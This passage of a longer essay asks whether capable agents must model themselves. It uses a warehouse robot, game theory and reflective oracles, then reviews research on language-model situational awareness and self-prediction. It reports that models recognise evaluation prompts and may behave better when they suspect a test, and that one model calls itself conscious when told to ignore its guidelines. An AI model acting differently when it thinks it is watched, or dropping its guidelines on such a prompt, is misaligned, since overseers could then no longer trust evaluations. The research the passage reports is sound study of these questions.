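Other tasks do depend on facts about the robot. Mapper is 80 centimetres wide, and some gaps are only 75. It weighs 300 kilograms, the goods lift carries 500, and today's pallet weighs 250. A plan that ignores these facts will fail. A designer could still keep Mapper out of the model by drawing the narrow gaps as walls and entering the lift's limit as 200. This works until someone fits Mapper with a wider tray or its battery ages. After that, Mapper can correct its plans only if something in its model represents its width, weight or charge.

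In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a theorem that makes this more precise, although it is not specifically about self-models. It extends the work of Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random, do well only on average and see only part of their environment. In the warehouse, Mapper has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a long trip after a full charge and a 20 per cent chance after a busy shift. Mapper has to bet on whether it will finish, but the corridor looks the same to its camera in both cases. If its memory does not distinguish the two cases, it will be right half the time on average, however it bets. If its memory does distinguish them, it can be right 80 per cent of the time. A robot that does nearly as well as possible on such bets must therefore keep some record that varies with its charge.

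Several other papers develop the theorem in the same direction. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that less general agents also encode a model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) concerns what an agent's memory must hold if it has to infer the structure of its environment from its own experience. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that real agents are competent only in some areas, so their behaviour may reveal only parts of their model. None of these results shows that an agent must have a model of itself as such.

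Two papers come closer to claiming that a planner must model itself. According to *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a sufficiently general model of an agent's surroundings must represent the agent too, because the agent is part of them. That follows if "sufficiently general" means that the model leaves nothing out, but planners can work with models that leave out nearly everything. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) says only that representing oneself as a subject with a past and a future "may be structurally required" for some forms of general intelligence.

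Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this type can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. Whether a planner must include itself in its model therefore depends on its goals. An agent that proves theorems on a computer somebody else maintains may never have a goal that depends on its own condition. An agent that runs a warehouse for years, with a body that wears out and a program that others update, will have such goals all the time, and its designers can't settle every relevant fact in advance. It will need some representation of the machine that it in fact is. But it could keep its battery record next to the lift's weight limit and treat both as facts about equipment.

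## Whether dealing with other agents requires seeing oneself as they do

Mapper can record its battery charge next to the lift's weight limit because the lift has no expectations of Mapper, but other agents do. Whether Mapper can safely drive onto a narrow bridge may depend on what the robot at the far end expects Mapper to do. To allow for this, a planner may have to recognise itself as the thing the other robot is watching (identification) and think of that robot as something that predicts and plans as the planner does (parity).

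### A meeting at a narrow bridge

Suppose Mapper and another firm's robot arrive at opposite ends of a bridge that has room for one. Each can go or wait. The outcomes are worth this much to Mapper:

| | The other waits | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper goes | 5 | −10 |
| Mapper waits | 1 | 3 |

The other robot watches how Mapper drives up and predicts its move, and it is right with probability q. It waits if it expects Mapper to go, and goes if it expects Mapper to wait. So the two moves are worth:

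*going: 5q − 10(1 − q) = 15q − 10*

*waiting: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q*

Going is better than waiting once q exceeds 11/13, or about 0.85. If the other robot is right 95 per cent of the time, going is worth 4.25 and waiting 2.9.

Now suppose that Mapper ignores the prediction and assumes the other robot goes half the time, whatever Mapper does. Going then seems to be worth −2.5 and waiting 2, so Mapper waits, and gets 1.35 less per meeting than it could have. Counting how often the other robot goes would make Mapper's estimate worse. Because Mapper always waits, the other robot goes 95 per cent of the time, and Mapper would conclude that going is worth −9.25. It would have the frequency right but miss that the other robot's move depends on Mapper's.

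### A learner with two numbers

Mapper can find the better move without knowing why it is better. A simple trial-and-error learner stores the average result of going and the average result of waiting. It usually picks the move with the higher average and occasionally tries the other. After a hundred attempts at going, its average for that move will typically be within about 0.3 of 4.25, which is close enough to distinguish it from 2.9. The learner has no model of itself, the bridge or the other robot. About five of those hundred attempts end in a crash. The learner also has to keep experimenting, because if it always picked the higher average, a crash on its first attempt would stop it from ever going again.

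Even a planner that understands the situation need not think of the other robot as an agent. A camera-equipped automatic barrier could take the robot's place, coming down when it predicts that Mapper will stop. If the barrier is right as often as the robot and the four outcomes are worth the same, the calculation does not change.

Mapper's calculation also leaves out the other robot's payoff. The other robot may be carrying blood to a hospital or returning empty, but this makes no difference to Mapper's choice unless it affects how the other robot moves. Mapper could know exactly how it looks from the far end of the bridge and use this knowledge only for its own benefit.

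The two numbers become inaccurate when something changes. Suppose a technician updates Mapper's driving software overnight, so that it brakes later than before. The other robot learned to read the old style of driving and is now right only 60 per cent of the time. Going is now worth −1 and waiting 2.2. A learner that has already made a hundred crossings will make about 35 more, and crash in about 14 of them, before its average for going falls below 2.9. A learner that gives more weight to recent results will change course sooner, but it also has to crash before it does.

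An agent could avoid these crashes if it knew that its driving has changed and that the other robot predicts it from its driving. To know this, it has to recognise that it is both the robot in the technician's notice and the one the other robot is watching. Reputation works in a similar way. If others in the warehouse hear that the silver robot never stops, they will give way to it, but only a robot that knows it is the silver one can plan on that from the start. Identification therefore gives an agent among others the same advantage it would give Ines with reports about her syringes. Parity is still optional, because a software update would confuse the barrier's camera just as much.

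*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes a general version of this complaint about trial and error. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to past data, which works if the environment stays the same. But other agents are learning too, so the environment keeps changing, and an agent needs to predict how they will change.

### From chess to Diplomacy

Some of the most successful game-playing programs have not needed to represent how they appear to an opponent. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a single neural network playing both sides. The network was always given the position from the perspective of the player to move, and it returned promising moves and an estimate of that player's chances. Its input therefore had one place for "my pieces" and another for "the opponent's pieces", but the two sides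 swapped places every turn. Like Prosser's creature on a line, AlphaZero had a point of view without representing who occupied it.

AlphaZero lost little by this because it played two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent expects. The bridge is different because both robots lose if they crash. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at the same time, is also different.

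In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Cicero predicted the moves of all seven players, including itself. For each rival, it used their conversation to predict both the rival's moves and its own, which gave it an estimate of what that rival would expect it to do. It then adjusted the predictions, assuming that players choose moves that are both advantageous and typical of humans. Finally, it chose its own move and wrote messages to match.

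Within the game, Cicero had inclusion, identification and parity, and used them to increase its own score. Its designers built them in, so its success shows that they are useful in negotiation but not that a program without them must do worse.

### When two agents predict each other

Cicero stopped adjusting its predictions after a limited number of rounds. Perfect predictors would run into a contradiction, which *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are programs that use no randomness, have read each other's code and always predict correctly. If the first is going to show heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. But the first predicts that too, so it shows tails instead. The same contradiction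 arises if the first is going to show tails. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

Agents that learn about each other face a related difficulty, known as the grain-of-truth problem. A Bayesian player starts with a list of strategies that the other player might be following, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights as it watches the other play. If the other's real strategy had any weight at the start, the player's predictions become accurate in the long run. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all the players in an endlessly repeated game have such a grain of truth in their lists, and each plays as well as it can given its beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. But the other player's real strategy is the best one given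 that player's own list, so each list has to contain the strategies that are best for players who have such lists.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example of a list that meets this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players repeat this game, and the list contains every strategy that cooperates until round *t*, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on, along with the version that never defects first. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list, because it is to cooperate until the other player is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect.

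If tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, is added to the list, the best reply may no longer be on it. The best reply may be to cooperate again after a defection to find out whether the other player will too, and no strategy on the list does that. Adding this new reply changes the other player's best reply, and so on. AIXI has the same problem, because a world with a second AIXI in it is not among the worlds it considers. Until 2016, only small lists like the first one were known to avoid this problem.

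### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the contradiction by allowing some randomness. They introduced the reflective oracle, the imaginary device that reflective AIXI uses. It answers whether the probability that a program M outputs 1 is greater than p, even if M itself consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

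Suppose someone writes a program to contradict the oracle. The program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes is wrong because it makes the program output 0, and a definite no is wrong because it makes the program output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, and the rule permits either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

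An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 1 and 0. Let u(1) and u(0) be their expected values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

*(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2*

and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½, which is the case exactly when action 1 is better. In Matching Pennies, let g be the probability that the first player shows heads and h the probability that the second does. For the first player, heads is worth h and tails 1 − h, so its program outputs 1 with probability h. The second player's program does so with probability 1 − g. If h were greater than ½, the oracle would tell the first player to show heads, so g would be 1. It would then tell the second player to show tails, and h would be 0. A value of h below ½ leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle's answers are consistent only if g and h are both ½, which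 is the game's Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this type always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. If both robots at the bridge have the payoffs in the table, there are three equilibria, each of which can therefore arise: the first robot goes and the second waits, the second goes and the first waits, or each goes with probability 4/17. In the last case they crash about once in 18 meetings, and each gets about 1.47 on average. So even if the robots have perfect insight into each other, which of them should cross depends on which oracle they consult.

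Leike and colleagues used the oracle to build a large enough list, which contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce. They proved that such a program can also carry out the best strategy for an agent with this list, so a world containing one of these agents is on another's list. They also found an oracle that, unlike AIXI, is limit computable. Their main result was about agents that do not know what game they are in. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* later gave a full statement and proof for the case Kalai and Lehrer had considered, in which the players know the game.

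In an unknown game, a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so it wins one round in three. The second could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads. But it began with a strong belief that departing from its routine would end all future reward, so it never finds out, like the learner whose first crossing ended in a crash. Agents can avoid this problem by using Thompson sampling, in which they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and act for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues proved that agents that do this come close to a Nash equilibrium even in unknown games.

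These agents have only part of the view of oneself as one among many. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which players are as ordinary a part of the world as rocks or clouds, so they describe the world as a program F(A₁, …, Aₙ) that runs the programs of all the agents. To evaluate an action, each agent puts that action in its own place in the brackets and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent is therefore included in its own model, and its program has the same form as everyone else's, which gives it a limited kind of parity with them. It also has to know which place is its own, but the mathematician specifies this in advance. In the model of Leike and colleagues, as in AIXI's, the agent's own actions come from outside the world it is modelling. That world can contain another agent with beliefs about it, so it may appear in its own model only through what the other agent expects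 of it.

These results also don't show that an agent needs a grain of truth. Having one guarantees accurate predictions in the long run, but an agent without one may still play well, as the learner with two numbers does.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent has a weighted list of universes. A universe here is a program that generates the agent's whole history, including its own actions as well as what it observes. After an action *a*, the agent changes the weight of each universe λ according to how well that universe predicted the action:

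*w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)*

Here *h* is the history so far, λ(a | h) is the probability of action *a* in universe λ given that history, and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of these probabilities over the whole list. The agent uses the new weights to predict what will happen next. Its action can therefore affect its expectations both by causing something and by providing evidence about which universe the agent is in. In Self-AIXI, which has separate lists for itself and its environment, an action is evidence only about the agent.

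The difference matters when agents resemble one another. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, or unrelated agents may have arrived at the same solution to a problem. The paper measures such links by comparing the weight of an agent and an environment together with the product of their separate weights:

*S = log [ w(agent, environment) / (w(agent) × w(environment)) ]*

If S is zero for every universe on the list, the agent behaves exactly like one with two separate lists. But S is not always zero for an agent that gives more weight to shorter programs. A universe with two copies of a program takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different programs of the same length, so universes with copies start with more weight.

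The list also has to include universes that contain agents of this kind. Reflective oracles make this possible, as does the paper's alternative, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor gives the prediction of the entire weighted list, whereas a reflective oracle answers questions about one program at a time. Programs on the list can consult the inductor, so an agent can look up what another agent will predict about the first agent's predictions without an infinite regress. However, all agents must start with the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

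### Playing against a copy

The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this view of oneself can change an agent's choice. An agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The standard argument is that the agent should defect, because it will get one more that way whatever the copy does. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects the copy to choose the same way, so it expects to get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

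It need not be certain that the other player is a copy. Let s be the probability that it is, and let p be the probability that a player who is not a copy would cooperate. Then the two moves are worth:

*cooperating: 2[s + (1 − s)p]*

*defecting: 1 + 2(1 − s)p*

The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy, whatever the value of p.

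The paper also works through a repeated version, in which the agents care only about the current round and so have no reason to fear retaliation. Each begins by giving a probability of α to the other's being a copy. Otherwise it assumes that the other's strategy is a random draw from a list. They really are copies, so they make the same move every time, and at first they defect. A copy was bound to match these defections, whereas a random strategy would have done so only with some probability m. The probability that the other is a copy therefore rises to

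*s = α / (α + (1 − α)m)*

and passes ½ once α is greater than m/(1 + m). Suppose α is 0.1. Half of all random strategies would defect in the first round, a quarter in the first two and a tenth in the first three. After three rounds s is about 0.53, and the agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If instead a fifth of random strategies would defect for ever, m never drops below 0.2, and the agents never begin to cooperate.

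This cooperation depends on the agent's decision theory as well as its view of itself as part of the world. The agent follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. An agent that followed it with the same list of universes would defect, because its choice has no effect on its copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that the evidential rule suits an agent whose choices are part of the world's natural course rather than interventions from outside. But the paper also gives new ways to cooperate as one reason for choosing this rule, so the cooperation is partly a product of that choice.

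The paper also describes an agent that cooperates without seeing itself as part of the world. This agent has only a list of environments, one of which copies whatever the agent does. If it gives that environment a high enough weight, it too comes to cooperate, and the threshold is the same. It falsely believes that its cooperation *causes* the other player to cooperate, and nothing in the game reveals the error.

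According to the paper, a high weight for the copying environment is harder to justify than a high weight for universes with two copies. Still, a program that repeats its last input is about as short as a program can be, so an agent that favours short programs would give it significant weight. The false belief that the other robot copies Mapper's moves would lead to wrong predictions in other situations. If a fault sent Mapper forward when it had decided to wait, Mapper would expect the other robot to move forward too if it believed in copying, but not if it thought they ran the same program. In this one simple game, though, an agent without the view does as well as an agent with it. This is the sort of counterexample that would refute the claim that competence among others requires the view, but it would need to extend to far richer settings to refute the claim in general.

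In richer settings the theory predicts much less. An agent may never depart from its usual behaviour because it believes that doing so would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe. The paper proves that any set of deterministic strategies, however foolish, can be optimal given beliefs that the agents' experience never contradicts. Predicting oneself therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, or even sensible play. No computer could run these agents exactly, and they predict each other consistently only because they all use the same oracle.

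Of the formal agents considered so far, these have the most complete view of themselves. Their universes include the programs that produce their own actions, and in the repeated game they draw their guesses about themselves and the other player from the same list of strategies. They don't have to work out which agent they are, because the history records the agent's actions separately from its observations. By contrast, a robot that saw the whole warehouse through ceiling cameras would have to work out which of the moving machines it was.

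### Learning to cooperate from varied partners

Researchers have also trained self-interested agents to cooperate without such a theory. Earlier methods often built in assumptions about how other agents learn, or divided the agents into simple learners and others that observe them learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) avoided both by using ordinary reinforcement learning to train sequence models, which choose each action based on what has happened so far, with a wide variety of partners. The agents learned to find a good response to a partner within a single episode. Weis and colleagues think this method could teach cooperation on a large scale.

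This supports the idea that training can produce much of the skill of dealing with others without anybody designing a self-model. It is harder to say whether the agents acquired one anyway. A partner that adapts is partly responding to the agent's own earlier moves, so an agent that predicts its partner well probably keeps some record of how the partner responds to those moves. The learner at the bridge has such a record in its two averages, but it doesn't represent itself as the one making the moves.

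### Why cooperating with a copy is not altruism

All these agents cooperate because they get more for themselves that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* justifies cooperating with a copy by the "higher personal reward" it brings. An altruistic agent in Nagel's sense would have a reason to act simply because another's interests were at stake.

One can tell the two apart by changing the other agent's interests without changing its behaviour. Suppose Mapper can press a button that saves its twin from a loss of 1,000 but makes Mapper lose 0.01. The twin has no button, the two will never meet again, and nobody will ever be able to do the same for Mapper. If Mapper wants only its own reward, it will not press the button, however well it understands that the twin is just like it. If Nagel is right, Mapper has a reason to press it.

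One can also keep the interests the same and remove the similarity. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 2, whether that player is a twin or a stranger. But if the stranger's choice is unrelated to the agent's, s is zero and the agent defects. The agent cooperated with the twin because their choices were linked, not because of the twin's loss. Agents that cooperate because they fear retaliation or want a good reputation are also serving their own goals, and they may stop when nobody is watching.

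Cooperation with a copy can look like altruism because both involve putting oneself in another's place. The agent in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma does this to predict what its twin will do. Nagel's tormentor, when someone asks how he would like the same treatment, has to consider what reason his victim's suffering gives him to stop. Mapper could predict its twin perfectly without ever considering what reasons another's suffering gives it.

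## Whether language models know which thing in the world they are

The robots and formal agents discussed so far have only the information about themselves that a designer or mathematician gave them. What a language model learns about itself depends largely on its training. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of books, web pages and code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model on sample dialogues and on judgments about which replies are better, and it becomes a chat model, which replies as an assistant. By then it has learned a great deal about language models, but it may or may not take itself to be one.

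Researchers study this as situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for it. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, it must be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and this knowledge must be self-locating. The paper illustrates the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

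### Reading about language models and being one

Suppose a model has read that language models often get long multiplications wrong, and it has a calculator available. It mentions multiplication when asked about the weaknesses of language models, but when asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, it doesn't use the calculator and gets the answer wrong. This model is in the same position as the amnesiac with the newspaper. A second model that has read the same things uses the calculator.

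The second model may be acting on the belief that it is a language model. But its training may have rewarded it for using calculators on long numbers, in which case it needs no such belief, just as the learner at the bridge needed only two averages. There would be better evidence of the belief if the model learned something new about a language model from a report that did not say "you", and then changed its behavior.

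Inclusion is also harder for a language model than for Pitt. The newspaper story is about him, but people wrote most of a model's training text before the model existed, so the text describes its predecessors. The model has to infer that a newer model exists, or its developers have to tell it.

It is unclear whether predicting text could teach a base model that it is a model. Training rewards it for predicting what people wrote, not for making true statements about itself. Berglund and colleagues suggested some ways self-locating knowledge might still help it predict text. Suppose a model's training text excludes any document whose first 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) match another's, and includes a paper explaining this rule. If the model recognized that the paper described its own training text, it could infer that when a document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the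 next token must be different. But Berglund and colleagues acknowledged that the model might learn the same pattern from examples first. They believed that base models at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did not know that they were language models.

### Chatbots that did not exist

Berglund and colleagues tested one ability that situational awareness seems to require. They invented seven chatbots and wrote descriptions of them, saying, for example, that Pangolin answers in German and Aardvark replies with a country's telephone code. They fine-tuned base models on these descriptions but showed them no examples of the chatbots' replies. Then they gave the models prompts that named a chatbot and asked a question in English. To answer as Pangolin, a model had to reply in German, although the prompt did not mention German.

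When the training text repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When the text described each chatbot in 300 different ways, the score rose to 17 per cent. It reached an average of 37 per cent when they added examples of three other chatbots doing what their descriptions said. The model always succeeded as the chatbot that repeats a stock phrase, 70 per cent of the time as the one that gives antonyms, and never as the one that answers in German. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder, and larger models did it better.

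In a harder version, the prompt referred to the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by a certain company. The model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that the company made Pangolin and that Pangolin spoke German. The best model scored 9 per cent.

The experiment tests the step from "that one does so" to "I do so" because the training text only says what some chatbot does, and the model has to turn this into its own behaviour. This step can also affect what a model learns from rewards. In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues rewarded a model slightly for writing cheerful film reviews and ten times as much for writing in German, without telling it about the second reward. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin, and whose prompts asked how Pangolin would respond, soon wrote 88 per cent of its reviews in German. A model not trained on those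 descriptions never discovered the larger reward.

But a model could pass these tests without any thought about itself. In the standard prompt, Pangolin was given a question and the model had to fill in Pangolin's reply. A novelist who knew that Pangolin spoke German could do that. Similarly, if someone asked the amnesiac what Brad Pitt does every morning, he could answer "he takes his medicine" and still not take any. His describing the action is visibly different from his performing it, but a language model produces text in both cases, so a German sentence it writes on Pangolin's behalf looks the same as one it writes as its own answer. When the largest model was told that it *was* Pangolin and allowed to reason before replying, its score rose only from 37 to 42 per cent. Even then the prompt supplied the name, so the model did not have to discover which chatbot it was, as the amnesiac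 has to discover which person he is.

Berglund and colleagues also found that their models learned identities in only one direction. Training a model on a sentence that named a man and said he was the mayor of a town did not make it more likely to produce his name when asked who the mayor was. If the same applied to "I am Heron 3", a model could give its name correctly when asked but fail to connect a report about Heron 3 with itself. It would then partly share the inability of Salje's god to think "I am that one".

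### Asking models what they are

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published a much broader test, the Situational Awareness Dataset. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories of task, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models must, among other things, report facts about themselves, recognise text they have written, work out the setting they are running in, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge, according to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025).

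Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, adapted several of these tasks and gave them to 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. One set of 1,456 questions concerns what the model can and cannot do, such as whether it needs three meals a day and whether it can use the present conversation to change how it replies in future. The models answered about 81 per cent of these correctly on average, where guessing would give 50. But the instructions specified that "you" meant the AI itself, so the models did not have to work out entirely for themselves which thing the questions were about. A person who knew something about AI could get a similar score by answering on a machine's behalf.

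A second set of 1,200 questions tests whether the model can tell if a given text comes from training, a test or real use. Some are phrased in the second person, such as whether the model's answer would probably feed into an evaluation of its abilities. Of all the tasks in *AwarenessBench* that people also took, this was the only one on which the median model did better than the human participants, who were engineers, doctoral students and high-school pupils. The result shows that models are good at recognising what tests look like. But the task has little to do with identification, because the engineers could recognise a typical test question without believing that anybody was evaluating them as a language model.

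These questions also prompt the model to think about testing. A model might answer them well but never wonder whether it is being tested unless asked, or it might notice a test that nobody had mentioned and behave better because of it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) faced the second possibility in *Strangers to Themselves*, where some of the most advanced models behaved almost uniformly well in simulated jobs. The researchers could not tell whether the models were safe in general or had recognised the simulation.

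The third task comes closer to testing whether a model knows which model it is. A model continues a short passage and later has to tell its continuation from the original human one. Its score is hard to compare with human performance because the researchers set the human score at 100 per cent after all three people in a pilot study made no mistakes. This assumption accounts for part of the large human lead in self-awareness that they report. A model could also succeed by spotting which text a machine had written. To show that it recognised its own writing, the model would have to distinguish that writing from other models' work.

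### Recognising one's own side of a conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with labels that mark each message as coming from the assistant, the user or the system. System messages contain the operator's instructions. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used these labels to test whether models distinguish their own messages from other people's. They presented each of 150 short, neutral descriptions as an assistant message, a user message and a system message, without changing the wording.

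Li and colleagues examined 25 models from 14 developers. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. In 13 of the models, these numbers set the assistant version of a message apart from the other two versions, which were more like each other. They call this difference a self-index. They also asked each model whether the message came from the model itself, the user or the system. Seven models answered "you" clearly more often for the assistant version. All seven were among the 13 with a self-index, an overlap that would have a probability of 0.004 if the two traits were unrelated.

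Li and colleagues tested whether the models use the index to answer by altering it in six of them. They replaced the small part of an assistant message's numbers that carried the index with the values from the user version. The models then identified the message as their own at most 7 per cent of the time. The opposite change made models identify user messages as their own, though the size of this effect varied greatly. The models could still report the last number in the message and do multiplication, so the changes had not simply damaged them.

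A further test used a guessing game and did not ask the models who had written anything. The system message explained the game, and the next message said that its writer had thought of a secret number. If that message carried the assistant's label, the model had the secret and should tell the user to start guessing, but if it carried the user's label, the model should guess. Several models played the right part, and when Li and colleagues altered the index, the models tended to switch parts. A stock reply to questions about authorship could not explain this. These models keep track of which side of the conversation is theirs and use that information to decide what to do.

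This is a limited kind of identification, because the self-index identifies the model's part in the conversation but not which model it is. The researchers had prepared the messages, so only the labels made them "the model's own". If a friend sends a message from my phone, it appears on my side of the screen, and I may later take it for mine. Similarly, a model that takes over a conversation from another halfway through could treat the earlier model's messages as its own.

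For one of the seven models, Qwen3.8-27B, recognition also depended heavily on formatting. Its template adds an empty block to each assistant message when it replies without reasoning first. Removing this block lowered the probability that the model identified its own messages as its own from 0.79 to 0.10. When it reasoned before answering, it still identified 63 per cent of them without the block.

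Twelve of the 25 models had neither trait. Neither trait was related to how well models answered graduate-level science questions, so a model can answer them well without marking its own messages. Two older Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lack the index. Li and colleagues suspect that it arises when developers train models to carry out long tasks, in which a model has to keep its own records apart from everything else it reads. If they are right, the science questions are a poor guide to whether a capable agent needs the index, because a model can answer them without keeping any records.

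### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another way to test self-knowledge is to have a model predict its own behaviour, as Ezra and colleagues did with 15 models. In one session, a model listed five words that it associated with a given word. In another, it had to say which of a set of words it would have listed. It also predicted whether it would answer various requests, some of them dangerous, and ranked questions by how difficult it would find them. Guessing would give 50 per cent on each task. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 73 per cent, but only 63 on the word lists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest scores on ordinary benchmarks, got 32 per cent when predicting which requests it would answer. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse requests that they then answered. Asked for a question that it would get wrong, a small Llama model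 proposed the capital of France, which it knew.

Someone can know who she is and still be bad at predicting herself. Ines knows which nurse on the rota she is, but not that she misreads the new syringes. A model can also predict itself correctly from general knowledge, since anybody familiar with chatbots could predict that one will refuse to help with a burglary. To isolate what a model knows about itself, researchers have to compare its predictions with those that someone could make without consulting it.

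Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison using nine tests of behaviour and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and how this varies between subjects such as law and physics. They then calculated the correlation between various predictions and the measured behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean the predictions were useless.

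| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own past results | 0.19 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the exact questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, from the exact questions, asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

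A model with special knowledge of its own tendencies should do better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general, but these models did not. Their answers about themselves matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (correlations of 0.25 and 0.27, respectively). When Blandfort and Pawar gave a second model the first model's past results, the second predicted the first's behaviour better than the first had. The models behaved very differently from one another on some of the tests, so they did have distinct tendencies to know about. The most advanced models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear improvement in predicting themselves, though the study could have missed a small one.

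The models seem to answer questions about themselves from what they have learned about AI assistants. They are like a man with amnesia who sees from his uniform that he is a bus driver. He can make a fair guess about how he spends his mornings, but it would fit his colleagues equally well, because he does not know which driver he is. For some purposes, it is enough to know what kind of thing one is. If a model has learned that AI assistants make mistakes in long multiplications, it needs only to recognize that it is an AI assistant to decide to use a calculator. To use a report that one particular model has a fault the others do not share, it would also need to identify which model it is.

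The word "you" did make one consistent difference. On tests where a high score meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The lower predictions were not more accurate.

### What chat training adds

Turning a base model into a chat model may change how it describes itself without a comparable change in its general knowledge. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced how self-description changes in two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published versions from many stages of training. She gave each version the same 40 test items and searched the training text for the phrases the models produced.

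When the base version of OLMo 2 continued a text, it mentioned an AI in the third person about 29 per cent of the time, as in a story where a chatbot replies to someone. It rarely wrote as an AI in the first person, and when it did, it was usually continuing such a story. By the end of base training, it produced about six continuations with a first-person AI for every hundred with a third-person one. In the finished chat model, the first-person ones were almost twice as common as the third-person ones. Šekrst describes this as training shifting the model from depicting an AI to writing as the AI depicted.

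OLMo 2 got the idea of a talking machine from internet text, and the additional training on dialogues taught it to speak as one. It had learned to predict text from about four trillion tokens, and the first set of sample dialogues contained about 0.65 billion, or one six-thousandth as many. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in Pythia's training text. It appears less than once per billion tokens in a collection similar to the one OLMo 2 first learned from, but 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the dialogues.

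The chat model described itself inconsistently. It denied being conscious 23 times out of 25 when asked, but said it was conscious 19 times out of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. This is weak evidence about identification, because someone can know which thing he is and still be persuaded to change his view of its nature. The diaries are stronger evidence. When Šekrst asked the model for a diary entry as itself, 24 of the 25 entries described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. The model was able to write about a machine's life, since about half of its entries did so when she asked for the diary of a fictional AI.

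The request for a diary may have led the model to imitate the human diaries in its training text. Still, a model that firmly believed it was a machine should have written as one. The models in this study are very small by current standards, with at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Šekrst allows that a large assistant with much more chat training might write as an AI unprompted.

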